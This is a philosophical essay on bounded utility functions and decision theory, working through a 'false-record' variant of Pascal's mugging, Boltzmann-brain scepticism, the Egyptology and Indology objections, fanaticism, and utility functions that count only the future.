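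The link can also work in the agent's favour. If a stranger can deliver only when the record is true, the possible gain counts for almost nothing, while the loss of the five dollars counts in full if the past was short. When q is 10^-20, the agent would refuse this stranger even if it were sure that he would deliver whenever the record was true.

This can happen without a mugger. Suppose a clinic sells a life-extending treatment that works only on bodies less than a thousand years old. An agent with a 10,000-year record and a one-in-a-billion doubt about it would spend its last five dollars on the treatment instead of on the extra day, provided that the treatment was reasonably likely to work on a young body. The treatment is useful to the agent only if the record is false, but the clinic hasn't tried to deceive anyone or raise any doubts.

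With other bounded functions, doubt about the past can affect a choice even without a link, but only to a limited extent. If an offer is equally likely to succeed whatever the past was, the agent's break-even credence lies between the lowest and highest values it would have if the agent knew which possible past was real. Take the function 100 − 100/n again and an agent with a record of a million units. If the agent comes to believe there is a one in a thousand chance that it has had only five, its break-even credence for an unlinked offer rises from one in a million to about one in six, so a mugger who raised this doubt would make his own task harder.

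A false-record mugger therefore needs more than an agent that is unsure of its past. Paying him must also be more likely to help if that past was short than if it was long. Fallenstein's mugger meets this condition by offering to extend the agent's life to a total of a googol years, which does nothing for an agent that has already lived longer than that. A mugger who instead offered a googol additional years, whatever the truth about the record, would still meet it if the agent found him more credible on the assumption that he was right about the simulation. With the exponential function and the figures above, an agent whose credence in a short past is below about 3 × 10^-48 can be sure of resisting a mugger whose offer works only if that past was short.

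## Whether the doubt about the record deserves any probability

An agent whose utility is 10^-30 utils below its upper bound can refuse the false-record mugger if its credence in his story is 10^-32. An agent closer to the bound needs an even lower credence. It is harder to justify a credence that small than to assign it.

### Three claims in one

The mugger claims that the agent's record is false, that he can extend its life to a googol years, and that he will do so if and only if it pays. To find the probability that all three claims are true, the agent multiplies its credence that the record is false by the probability that the mugger has this power if the record is false, and then by the probability that someone with the power would use it only in return for payment. If the first credence is 10^-18 and the other two are one in ten, the result is 10^-20, the figure in the earlier examples.

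Bostrom's Pascal divides his mugger's claim in a similar way. In the passage that *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* quotes, he gives a one in a quadrillion chance that the man has magic powers and a one in ten chance that he would then keep his promises, which multiply to one in 10 quadrillion. Nearly all of the improbability therefore comes from the claim to magic powers.

A commenter on that post objected that the credence should depend on what is promised, since Pascal should have thought the man about 80% likely to perform an easy card trick. That defends against a mugger who wins by raising his offer, but Fallenstein's mugger never needs to raise his.

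Nearly all of the improbability in his story comes from the false record. If somebody has given a billion-year-old agent the memories of a far longer life, then beings outside the simulation have great control over the agent, and they may be able to lengthen its life just by leaving the simulation running. They would have to run it about 10^91 times as long as they have so far, which might strain even their computing resources. The "only if" matters too, because a generous being might extend the agent's life without payment, in which case paying the five dollars would make no difference.

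The mugger's story adds little to the agent's doubt about the record, but it gives the agent a way to act on that doubt by paying five dollars. Suppose liars tell the agent this story on one day in a million, whether or not the record is true, since a simulation can contain liars too. Suppose also that, if the record is false, genuine visitors from outside tell it on one day in a billion. The agent is then 1.001 times as likely to hear the story if the record is false, so hearing it raises the agent's credence in a false record by a tenth of a percent of its earlier value. On the same figures, if the record is false, about one in a thousand of the people who tell the story is genuine, which is far more than the offer needs. In that case the five dollars belong to a billion-year-old and are worth 10^-9 utils, so a one in nineteen billion chance of gaining 19 utils is enough to outweigh them.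 If the record is true, the five dollars are worth 10^-30 utils, which raises the required chance by only a tenth of a percent when the agent's credence in a false record is 10^-18.

### Why a longer record does not remove the doubt

One might expect the evidence for a long life to pile up as the life goes on, until the doubt becomes negligible. Under a simplicity prior this doesn't happen. Take any computer program that generates a world in which the agent really lives 4↑↑↑↑4 years and ends up with its present record. Now add some instructions: run that program, copy the old agent's memories into a billion-year-old, and carry on from there. The new program produces exactly the same record and is longer only by the added instructions. If they take 1,000 bits, the new program has 2^-1000, or about 10^-301, times the probability of the old one. No memory can change that ratio, because both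 programs produce every memory the agent has. And the instructions are no longer for a life of 4↑↑↑↑4 years than for a life of a trillion. (In this version somebody did live the long life, but it wasn't this agent, whose utility depends on its own years.)

So the probability of the doubt has a lower bound, and the value of five dollars eventually falls below it. Suppose the utility function is 100 − 100/n, where n is the number of units of good the agent has had, so that five dollars are worth about 100/n² utils. If the mugger has a one in a hundred chance of delivering when the record is false, the agent starts to pay once it has had a little under 10^152 units of good. The agent would be safe at every age only if its credence that the record is false fell as fast as 1/n², which a simplicity prior does not ensure.

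The size of the record can itself be a reason to doubt it. Fallenstein presents the long life as something impossible that happens anyway. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, and nobody could fit 4↑↑↑↑4 years of fun into it. An agent that grew up with that physics has to weigh the chance that physics allows such a life after all against the chance that its memory is wrong. If it would have assigned a probability of one in 10^15 to really living that long and one in 10^12 to having a false record of it, then once it has such a record, the odds are a thousand to one that the record is false.

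A mind of limited size has a further reason to doubt the record. If it can store 10^18 bits, it has 2^(10^18) possible states, and as one reader of the scenario pointed out, even a mind the size of Jupiter would run through all its states almost at the beginning of such a life. After that, it can't work out from its memories of particular years how many it has lived, and its only evidence of its age is a tally. The tally 4↑↑↑↑4 is only six characters long and would be much easier to fake than a life of that length.

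### Beings who punish payment

For every being who would extend the agent's life if the agent pays, one can imagine another who would do so only if the agent refuses. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argued that the mugger's offer must also raise the probability of other unlikely hypotheses, such as that he is an evil tempter. The commenter saw no reason to think the offer raises any of them enough to distinguish a mugger from a rock in the road, which might be a superpowerful alien with demands of its own.

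Let p₊ be the probability that paying brings the googol years and refusing does not, and p₋ the probability of the reverse. If c now stands for the whole expected cost of giving up five dollars, including what they would be worth to a billion-year-old if the record is false, the agent should pay if

(p₊ − p₋) × 19 > c.

An agent that knows it is a billion years old doesn't need to ask whether p₊ and p₋ cancel, because five dollars are worth enough to it that credences of around 10^-20 make no difference. But for the long-lived agent with a doubt of 10^-18, c is only about 10^-27 utils, so p₊ and p₋ must agree to within about 5 × 10^-29. When p₊ is 10^-20, they must match to one part in 190 million.

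Yudkowsky's essay *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) gives a reason to expect no such match. Even if a mugger were exactly as likely beforehand to save a vast number of people as to kill them, he would not be exactly as likely to say "save" in both cases. Similarly, a being who rewards payment is probably more inclined to ask for money than one who punishes it, and even a very slight difference is enough to prevent an exact match.

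The agent might instead decide that anyone who makes such an offer is probably testing it, so that p₋ is the larger of the two probabilities. It then keeps its five dollars, but only because it fears examiners it can't see, and it will pay the next stranger who persuades it that the examiners like generosity.

### One longer life

The original mugging would fail under Hanson's penalty on hypotheses that let one person decide the fate of a vast number of others. *Pascal's Muggle* sets out the reasoning. Someone counts as solely responsible for an event if the causal chain leading to it passes through no more than ten people's decisions, so at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one event. If each person's fate is settled on at most ten occasions, an agent picked at random has at most a 100/X chance of being solely responsible for the fates of X people. When X is 3↑↑↑3, the penalty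 cancels the size of the offer.

The false-record mugger offers one person a longer life. X is therefore 1, and there is no penalty because everyone can affect their own life.

Yudkowsky also states the penalty in terms of nodes in a network of causes and effects, rather than people. A node picked at random has at most a 100/X chance of being in a unique position to affect X others. If each year of life counts as one node, the penalty on an offer of a googol years is about 10^-98, far below one in nineteen billion, so the agent would refuse if it had only the mugger's word. But about 326 bits of evidence could overcome odds of 10^98 to one, and Yudkowsky estimates that the eyes send the brain about a million bits a second.

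Counting nodes can even favour the mugger. Yudkowsky imagines a state of affairs that would justify the penalty, in which each universe's share of reality is divided among all its nodes. Suppose the agent's record gives its age to the day. If the agent lives for at least 4↑↑↑↑4 years, the record is correct on only one day, which gets a correspondingly minute share of its universe's reality. In a universe with room for only a googol years, the day on which somebody has a false record of that age gets a share of about one in 4 × 10^102. The false record would still be far more probable than the true one even if a forger had to make up 10^18 bits of memory one at a time, lowering its probability by a factor of 2^(10^18). The advantage disappears if the record says only that the agent is immensely old, because that is true on most days of a long enough life.

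A reader of Fallenstein's post noted that the penalty has a more general weakness because it works only for an agent that is practically certain of it. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it has misunderstood how to reason about its place in the universe, the penalty can lower its credence by at most a factor of 100.

### Proof and credit

A mugger from outside the simulation should be able to demonstrate his powers. In *Pascal's Muggle* he opens a gap in the sky, edged with blue fire. The agent loses nothing by asking for such a demonstration before it pays. One reader proposed a similar test, in which the agent offers to borrow the five dollars from the mugger and defer the first 1,200 monthly repayments, giving him a century to deliver. Another suggested asking him for an insurance policy against his failure, on the theory that anyone who believed in the deal would be willing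 to sell one.

How much a refusal lowers the agent's credence that the visitor is genuine depends on how often genuine visitors would refuse too. If liars always refuse and genuine visitors refuse one time in a thousand, a refusal lowers that credence from 10^-20 to 10^-23. With 10^-30 utils of room left, the agent still pays. It would decline to pay only if it believed that fewer than one genuine visitor in 190 million would refuse the loan, and it can hardly know that much about beings outside its universe, who may have rules against lending.

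Proof of the mugger's powers would not prove the rest of his story. A gap in the sky would suggest that somebody controls the agent's surroundings and could perhaps have tampered with its memory. But the agent might have lived all 4↑↑↑↑4 years inside a simulation. Its record of those years would then be true, and another googol years would be worth almost nothing to it.

Yudkowsky's mugger also tries to persuade his victim without showing the proof. He asks the victim to imagine the gap in the sky and gets him to admit that he would then take the claim seriously. Yudkowsky estimates that nothing a person could experience in a century would favour one hypothesis over another by more than 10^(10^26) to one. The mugger concludes that if some experience would persuade the victim, he must already give the claim a probability of at least about 10^-(10^26). Yudkowsky replies that real people can't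 work out everything their beliefs imply, and that a sufficiently strange sight may show them that their first estimate was mistaken, but only if they actually see it.

That may be a fair excuse for a human being, but not for an agent that has human senses and reasons consistently. If such an agent assigns a probability far below 10^-(10^26) to its record being false, it must go on trusting its memory for the next century, even if the mugger halts the simulation and shows it the machine.

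### Doubt that undermines itself

Everything the agent has learned about simulations and liars comes from its memory. If it stops trusting its memory, it seems to lose its grounds for taking the mugger seriously.

Cosmologists have a similar problem. In a universe that lasts long enough, matter will occasionally come together by chance to form a Boltzmann brain, a conscious brain with false memories. Some theories predict vastly more of these than of ordinary observers, and anyone who accepts such a theory seems forced to conclude that they are probably a Boltzmann brain. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that their beliefs about physics, and the reasoning that led them to this conclusion, would then probably be wrong too. The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), calls such theories cognitively unstable, because nobody can believe one and also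 believe they have good reason to. He recommends setting their prior probability to "zero (or at least very close to it)".

Whether the old agent is protected depends on the words in brackets, though they hardly matter to a cosmologist. A probability of zero would protect the agent at any age, but a probability of 10^-301 would not.

Carroll's argument is directed at people who conclude that their memories are *probably* false. An agent that assigns a probability of one in 10^18 to its record being false still trusts its memory almost completely, so it can use what it remembers about simulations to arrive at that figure without undermining its own reasoning.

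The source of the doubt also matters. Dogramaci (2019), in *Does my total evidence support that I’m a Boltzmann Brain?*, describes a drug trial in which 90% of the subjects get a drug that makes them see an apple. A subject who sees an apple should conclude that it is probably a hallucination, and can still believe in the trial. But someone who concludes that they are a Boltzmann brain has to give up the science that led them to that conclusion. The agent's doubt could be of either kind. It depends on the record if it comes from the agent's memory that its civilisation liked to run simulations full of false memories. If it comes from a simplicity prior, it doesn't depend on any memories, so discarding them doesn't weaken it.

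Elga (2025) argues in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* that even doubts of the first kind are stable. In his example, you swallow a pill from what you took to be an aspirin bottle, then read on the label that it is Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If you believe the label, you have reason not to believe it. Elga resolves this by asking which situations would have made you seem to see those words. If Labelscramble is the only hallucinogen around and the bottle is certain to be correctly labelled, you must have taken it. If many other explanations, such as a different drug, a misprinted label or failing eyes, were each about as likely to produce the experience, you should be confident that something is wrong but give little credence to any one explanation.

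A record of 4↑↑↑↑4 years could be like that label. Pittard similarly argues in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge* that apparent evidence for a self-undermining cosmological theory is a reason to suspect that one has been misled somehow, but not that one is a Boltzmann brain. The agent could likewise suspect its record without accepting the mugger's account of it. But even if there are a million equally good explanations of what is wrong, the mugger's still has a millionth of their total probability, and the offer needs a probability of only one in nineteen billion.

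*Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (Page 2017) holds that ordinary probabilistic reasoning can deal with Boltzmann brains without a special principle about instability. *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain* (Dogramaci and Schoenfield 2024) shows one way to do this. A random brain could have any jumble of experiences, while an ordinary observer's experiences have to make reasonable sense. Coherent experience is therefore less likely for a random brain, so having it is no reason to think that you are one. The agent can use this argument against the possibility that its record came about by chance, but not against the possibility that the record was forged, because a forger would take care to make it coherent.

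Distrust of memory weakens the mugger's case in one respect. When the agent considers what paying would do if the record is false, it can no longer rely on having learned that people keep their promises more often than chance. This brings the being who rewards payment and the being who punishes it closer in probability. But to cancel out, their probabilities would still have to match to one part in 190 million, and under a simplicity prior, one being is twice as probable as the other if its description is just one bit shorter.

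The agent could still follow Carroll and assign this doubt zero probability. Carroll admits that we might be random fluctuations with false memories, and that no evidence could do much to reassure us, but he objects to entertaining the idea because "it's no way to go through life". Dogramaci agrees that the belief is unstable but denies that this alone is sufficient reason to reject it. Carroll also assigns zero to whole theories on which deceived observers are the great majority. A world where false records are rare, and the agent happens to have one, is not unstable in his sense.

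It would also be hard to give zero probability to every possibility that the record is false. Memories go wrong in ordinary ways, and the agent may well have counted some century twice. It has to give some probability to having had a millionth less good than it remembers, and presumably some to having had half as much, so it would need to decide where the probability drops to zero. Carroll himself thinks it dubious to assume that we are not observers with inaccurate memories, since there are many such people around us.

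His case for zero probability is partly practical, because he thinks a person who took such possibilities seriously would have no basis for science or anything else. If that is the reason, the agent can leave the doubt out of its decisions without having to believe that its record must be true.

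## Choices that depend on an unalterable past

An agent that trusts its record completely is safe from the false-record mugger. But if its utility function has a ceiling, the amount of good in the past can still affect what it should do. Critics of bounded utility usually raise this problem for an agent that cares about everyone's welfare and not only its own, since its choices could then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

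### How well the Egyptians lived

Suppose an agent's utility depends on the total welfare in the history of the world, past and future. Let n be the number of units of welfare, where one unit is a thousand happy lives, and let

u(n) = n/(n + 10).

The ceiling is 1. The agent can add 10 units for certain, or take a gamble with an even chance of adding 60 units or nothing. The world also contains some background value, meaning value that exists whatever the agent chooses, such as the welfare of people long dead. The expected utilities are:

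| Background value | Sure 10 units | Even chance of 60 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.429 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.917 | 0.925 |

When the background consists only of ancient Egypt, the agent should play safe if 4,000 Egyptians had happy lives and gamble if 6,000 did, even though neither option affects the Egyptians.

The preference reverses because the curve flattens as n grows. With no background value, 60 units are worth only 1.7 times as much as 10, so an even chance of 60 is worth less than a certain 10. With a background of 100, 60 more units are worth 4.2 times as much as 10 more, so the even chance is worth more.

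A larger background also makes this agent easier to mug, as more good years did for the agent with the function 100 − 100/n. If the agent gave the mugger the same credence as Pascal does in Bostrom's story, it would keep its money in a world with a short history but could lose it if that history were long and happy.

Philosophers first made this complaint about average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) traces it to a 1981 article by Jeff McMahan, though people often credit Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a couple can have a child whose life would contain 50 units of welfare. The child raises the average if everyone else who ever lives has 49 on average, but lowers it if the ancient Egyptians lived well enough to bring that average to 51. The couple would therefore have to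 study Egyptology to know whether having the child is best.

Total utilitarianism avoids the problem because the child adds 50 units to the total no matter how the Egyptians lived. An agent that applies a bounded function to the total also prefers a larger total, so it ranks options the same way when it knows what they will lead to. How the Egyptians lived can affect its choice only when it is choosing between gambles.

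### Background Independence

This agent violates a principle that Wilkinson calls Background Independence. Under this principle, if gamble L is at least as good as gamble M, it must remain so when the same value is added to every possible outcome of both. In the example, adding 100 to every outcome reverses the ranking. Wilkinson credits Beckstead and Thomas with pointing out that bounded utility makes comparisons depend in this strange way on events that are the same in every outcome.

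Wilkinson defends the principle partly on the ground that a unit of moral value is always worth one unit, however many there already are. A defender of bounded utility can accept this, since the curve may express caution about risk and not a belief that later lives matter less. But it is hard to see why a good history should make the agent less cautious. A rich person can reasonably take bets that a poor person should refuse, because the rich person will still be comfortable after losing. People who lose out today get no such comfort from the happiness of the Egyptians. (The dependence is less strange for Fallenstein's agent, since the good years behind it are at least its own.)

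The agent can also end up sacrificing welfare to learn about the past. Suppose it thinks the background is equally likely to be 0 or 100 units. Without further information it should take the sure 10 units, but if it learned that the background was 100, it would gamble. It would therefore give up 0.3 units, or 300 happy lives, for an excavation that settled how well people lived thousands of years ago.

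The exponential function seems to escape, because a known past changes none of its choices. The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, uses a function with the same property:

U(n) = −2^(−n).

The utility function has an upper bound of 0, and if n counts happy lives, it never falls below −1. But n is negative when a history contains more misery than happiness, and utility then has no lower bound. At n = −100, it is about −10^30. An agent at n = 0 would accept a certain loss of 33 units to avert a one in 10^20 chance of losing 100. The agent can therefore resist the rewards that Bostrom's mugger promises, but not the threats in Yudkowsky's version.

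Russell proves a more general result, without assuming expected utility, that Background Independence and several other principles together imply fanaticism about gains or about losses. Fanaticism about gains is the recklessness that Beckstead and Thomas describe, the view that however small the chance of a prize, it is better than a sure good if the prize is big enough. Fanaticism about losses is the corresponding view about avoiding disasters.

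An agent whose utility function has both a floor and a ceiling must therefore let the past influence some of its choices, and a terrible past can lead to odd ones. Extend the first function to negative totals by letting u(n) = n/(10 + |n|), so that it runs from −1 to 1. With a background of −100, the agent prefers a 50% chance of gaining 19 units to a sure gain of 10, although the gamble yields only 9.5 on average. The curve must flatten near the floor, so further losses there barely lower the agent's utility.

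### Distant galaxies

Beckstead and Thomas make a similar objection about distant places, and Russell sets it out in detail. The objection applies to every theory that avoids fanaticism, as long as "better than" is transitive.

Suppose option X offers a 50% chance of N units, where N is as large as you like, and option Y offers a 1% chance of 990 units. X is obviously better. Suppose there is also a distant galaxy, A, which the agent can't affect. It contains 990 units exactly when X would succeed, and nothing otherwise.

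| | 50% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | N | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 990 | 0 |
| A | 990 | 0 | 0 |
| X and A | N + 990 | 0 | 0 |
| Y and A | 990 | 990 | 0 |

With the utility function n/(n + 10), 990 units have a utility of 0.99. X together with the galaxy has an expected utility of less than 0.5, however large N is. Y together with the galaxy has an expected utility of 0.51 × 0.99, or about 0.505. The agent should therefore choose Y and give up an even chance of an unlimited amount of good, because of what may be happening in a galaxy it will never reach.

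To avoid every case like this, an agent would have to accept any slight cut in the probability of a prize if the prize grew enough. A chain of such trades, like the one in the Lifespan Dilemma, would leave it with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. An agent that stops somewhere along the chain must, at that step, prefer the equivalent of Y when the galaxy is not empty, even though it prefers X to Y when the galaxy is empty.

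### When nobody knows how good the past was

The galaxy in this example is linked to the agent's options, since it is full exactly when X would succeed. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), the philosopher Christian Tarsney studies background value that is uncertain but has no such link. He gives the example of a young person choosing a retirement fund. She cares about her total wealth at 65, which is the value of her shares in the fund plus everything else she will own.

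Tarsney relies on the principle of stochastic dominance, which hardly any decision theorist disputes. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Any agent that maximises expected utility and prefers more value to less will choose the dominant option, whatever the shape of its utility function, provided the expectations are finite.

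His basic case is a choice between doing nothing and taking a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. If the background is known, neither option dominates, because gambling gives a higher chance of saving two lives but also a higher chance of causing a death.

When the background is uncertain, the gamble can change whether the total reaches a given target. Winning turns a miss into a success if the background is up to two lives short of the target, and losing turns a success into a miss if the background is less than one life above it. Winning and losing are equally likely, but the range in which winning helps is twice as wide. So the gamble raises the chance of reaching any target unless the background is at least twice as likely, per life, to fall in the range just above the target as in the range just below it.

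Suppose the background is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. For every target from 2 to 99, the gamble raises the chance of success by half a percentage point. For a target of 1 it makes no difference, and for a target of 0 it lowers the chance from 100% to 99.5%, which prevents dominance. This exception disappears if the background has no lowest possible value and its probabilities tail off gradually enough. Tarsney shows that a change of no more than a factor of two within a range of three lives is gradual enough.

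In that case the gamble is better for everyone who wants a higher total, including agents with bounded utility functions who would refuse it if they knew the background was zero.

Even modest uncertainty about the background has a large effect. Tarsney takes a distribution with a 95% chance that the background is within 500 lives of its central value. He keeps the 50% chance of causing one death and varies the chance of saving two lives. The gamble has a higher expected value than doing nothing when that chance is above 25%, and it is dominant above about 25.2%. If success saves 2,000 lives, the thresholds are 0.025% and 0.3%. The dominance threshold is therefore close to the expected value threshold for ordinary gambles but much higher for long shots.

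With a fixed amount of uncertainty, some long shots can never dominate. Tarsney compares saving one life for certain with a small chance of saving an astronomical number. He measures the uncertainty by the width of the shortest range that has a 50% chance of containing the background. The long shot can dominate only if its probability is at least roughly one divided by that width. He thinks the width should be at least a billion lives for someone who cares about all the welfare in the universe, because nobody knows how big the universe is or how many beings live in it.

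A ceiling on utility therefore protects an agent less than it seemed to. If the uncertainty has a width of a billion lives, an agent that applies a bounded function to the total should let one person die for a one in ten million chance of saving 10^52 others, just as an agent with an unbounded function would. If the chance is only 10^-30 and the uncertainty is no wider, the long shot does not dominate, and the agent can still choose to save the one person. Tarsney thinks the first verdict would mean that some gambles that look fanatical are better justified than anyone had realised, and he would not count it as a reason to reject dominance.

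### The Indology objection

Wilkinson uses Tarsney's result against people who reject fanaticism but accept Background Independence. Rejecting fanaticism means that, for some sure good v and some small probability ε, v is at least as good as any prize at probability ε. For example, v could be one life and ε one in a million. Background Independence then implies that learning exactly how well people lived in the past should never make a one-in-a-million chance of any prize better than the sure life.

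But suppose the agent doesn't know how well people in the past lived. If its uncertainty is about a million lives wide, has a suitable shape and is independent of its options, the long shot dominates when the prize is large enough, so the agent must prefer it.

Wilkinson sets this example in the Indus Valley, whose Bronze Age civilisation lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE. Archaeologists began work there much later than in Egypt, so they still have much to learn. The agent could spend years digging until it knew exactly how much welfare the civilisation contained. It already knows that, whatever it finds, it will judge the long shot no better than the sure life. Until then, however, it must judge the long shot better. Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational, and more absurd than fanaticism.

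An agent with a bounded utility function does not have this problem. When the past is uncertain and independent of the agent's options, the expected utility of each option is an average of its expected utilities on each possible past. If the long shot is better on average, it must be better on at least some of those pasts, so the research might change the agent's mind. Known facts about the past can still affect this agent's choices, so the Egyptology objection applies to it, though the Indology objection does not.

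The exponential agent satisfies Background Independence but can't compare the options in Wilkinson's example, because both have an expected utility of minus infinity. The agent's utility has no floor, and the uncertainty about the past follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that very bad pasts remain fairly probable.

### Whether the critics can do better

Russell argues that fanaticism faces its own version of the Indology objection. If fanaticism is true, one can construct a game like the St Petersburg game that is better than any of the prizes it could pay. Let X and Y be two such games, played independently, with slightly larger prizes in Y. Y is better because it stochastically dominates X. But once Y has paid out, the player has only a finite prize and would rather have an unplayed X. Anyone who chooses Y therefore knows in advance that they will wish they had chosen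 X, whatever Y pays. Russell concludes that the principle behind the Indology objection, combined with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false. Expected utility theory with a bounded utility function satisfies both principles.

The objection about distant galaxies has a similar weakness. In its general form, it relies on Separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. Russell uses results by Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues and by Zachary Goodsell to show that Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance if the total is all that matters.

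Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, explains the conflict with a coin toss. Option H pays the prize of a St Petersburg game if the coin lands heads, option T pays it if the coin lands tails, and each otherwise pays nothing. The two options are equally good. But suppose a distant galaxy also receives whatever H would pay, whichever option is chosen. Choosing H then gives a total of 0 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Choosing T gives 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. The galaxy's payoff alone has made T strictly better.

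Wilkinson accepts that Separability fails and replaces it with a weaker version that applies only when the distant prospect is independent, meaning that its outcome gives no information about the outcomes of the agent's options. This avoids the contradiction, because what the galaxy gets from H depends on the same coin as the agent's options. It also excludes Beckstead and Thomas's example, where the galaxy is full exactly when X succeeds. But what happened in ancient Egypt is normally independent of how our choices turn out, and Tarsney's result requires only independent uncertainty. Wilkinson can therefore still derive fanaticism from the weaker principle and stochastic dominance.

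Russell had considered a different restriction, to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. Wilkinson objects that present choices could still depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St Petersburg game. Even without such games, the value of life in ancient Egypt could lie anywhere within some range, so it has infinitely many possible values.

Wilkinson also has to explain why the principle should hold for independent prospects when it fails in general. One possible reason is that linked prospects can double a bet or hedge it. When the galaxy gets H, for example, choosing H doubles the bet and choosing T hedges it. Wilkinson rejects this reason because his weaker principle, together with stochastic dominance, implies almost all the verdicts of expected value theory, which hardly allows for caring about hedges.

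He prefers to compare the options separately for each possible amount of background value. If Egypt contributed 100 units, every outcome of both options is 100 units higher, and if it contributed 200, every outcome is 200 higher. The agent is therefore comparing the same two options each time, shifted by a constant. If one option is better in every comparison, it should be better overall. The two independent St Petersburg games are not a counterexample, because there the agent compares a fresh game with a different sure prize each time, so the options do not stay the same.

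An agent with a bounded utility function can agree that an option that is better in every case is better overall. But it rejects Background Independence, the assumption that shifting both options by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged. Wilkinson's later arguments therefore add little to the case against this agent, since it has to answer the original Egyptology objection anyway. They are a bigger problem for people who try to avoid fanaticism while keeping Background Independence. Russell finds every consistent position strange and does not choose between them.

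### The link that the mugger supplies

The Egyptology objection and the false-record mugging both rely on the fact that, near a utility function's upper bound, an extra unit of good adds more utility if the past contained less good. But the Egyptology objection doesn't require any connection between the past and the agent's options. In the false-record mugging, the mugger creates one by making an offer that can succeed only if the past was short.

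Background Independence does not protect an agent against such a link. The exponential agent satisfies it for every known past and still pays the false-record mugger. Tarsney's result does not explain why the agent pays, because it concerns uncertainty without such a link. The result also requires a background with no lowest value, and the lowest value on Fallenstein's scale is zero years of fun.

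If an agent refuses the mugger's odds when it has no past to consider, the general form of Separability would keep its past from changing that choice, because this form also covers linked prospects. Russell describes a bounded utility function that satisfies it. The agent applies one bounded function to nearby events and another to distant ones, then adds the results. If the past takes the place of the distant region, it contributes the same expected utility whatever the agent chooses, even if it is linked to the offer.

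The drawback is that gains in one region can't always make up for losses in the other. If each region can contribute at most 50 utils and the distant one already contributes 49.9, no improvement there can make up for the loss of a single util nearby. Moving happy people from one region to the other can also make the world better or worse, even if their lives are otherwise unchanged.

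## Changing what the utility function counts

Russell's function gives nearby and distant events one bounded term each, and an agent could put its past in the distant term. But if the boundary between the terms stays at a fixed date, good years after that date add up too, and the agent ends up near the upper bound of the nearby term. To avoid this, the boundary would have to move with the present. Past years would then never affect a choice, so the agent might as well stop counting them.

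### Counting only the future

One reader of Fallenstein's post proposed a future-only utility function, while admitting that it looked like an ugly hack. Such a function counts only what happens from now on, so it starts afresh at every moment. If an agent that has lived 4↑↑↑↑4 years dies tonight, a whole-life function still gives it almost 100 utils, but a future-only function gives it 0. An agent with a future-only function therefore has as much reason to stay alive as it ever did.

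Suppose the agent expects nearly 100 utils from the future if it survives the night, and that five dollars would buy a one in 10^12 reduction in its risk of dying before morning. The five dollars are then worth about 10^-10 utils, whatever the agent's age. If the agent gives the mugger's promise a credence of 10^-20, the promise is worth at most 10^-18 utils, so the agent refuses. The accuracy of the agent's record of its past matters only as evidence about its future.

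The five dollars keep their value only if they can still buy a meaningful gain in utility. If the agent were certain of another 4↑↑↑↑4 good years whatever it did, it would be as close to the ceiling as before, and a mugger could tell it that its long *future* was an illusion. But nobody can count on a future the way they can count on years they have already lived, and an agent with any doubt about surviving the night can usually find a use for five dollars.

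The cost shows up in the agent's plans. Take the function u(n) = n/(n + 10), where n is now the number of good years still to come, and two plans that both begin with the same ten years:

| | Sure plan | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 20 years: 0.667 | even chance of 10 or 60 years: 0.679 |
| Ten years on | 10 more years: 0.500 | even chance of 50 more years or none: 0.417 |

Today the agent prefers the gamble. Ten years later, just before the coin toss, it prefers the sure plan, although it has learned nothing new. An agent that counts its whole life would still compare 20 years with an even chance of 10 or 60, and would stick with the gamble. The agent that counts only its future would pay a dollar today to exchange the sure plan for the gamble and another dollar in ten years to change back, if a dollar means little to it.

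The economist Robert Strotz studied reversals like this in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He considered people who give less weight to pleasures the further off they are. If such people reconsider their plans later, they will generally abandon them, unless the weights fall by the same proportion every year. Strotz describes two ways of coping. People can bind themselves in advance, like Ulysses at the mast, or choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out. An agent that does the second knows today that it will back out of the gamble, so it keeps its two dollars and settles for the 20 years, even though it currently prefers the gamble.

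The commenters under Fallenstein's post came to a similar point by way of toxic waste. One of them complained that a future-only agent would dump it in its own house, as long as it only got sick far in the future. If the next fifty healthy years are worth 90 of the 100 utils, all later years have to share the other 10, and the agent will accept about ten days in bed later for one free day now. Another answered that resetting the scale has nothing to do with this. Whether the next fifty years bring 90 of 100 available utils or 0.09 of 0.1, the trade-off is the same. They ended up agreeing that a reset makes a difference only when the weights don't fall at a constant rate, which is Strotz's condition. (The complaint also assumes that the scale gives each period its own share of utils. If the agent applies the function to its total of healthy days, a day in fifty years adds as much to the total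 as a day now.)

A second dispute concerned agents that can rewrite themselves. A reader argued that such an agent wouldn't keep a future-only function for long, since its present goals would be better served if its later self shared them. The reply was that the later self can't change its past, so there is little reason to make it care about the past. But caring about the past can change what the later self chooses. In the choice at year ten, neither option affects the ten years already lived, but the agent's decision depends on whether it counts them. Today's self therefore has a reason to make its later selves count from today's date. The agent would then build up a record, and after 4↑↑↑↑4 more years the false-record mugger could return.

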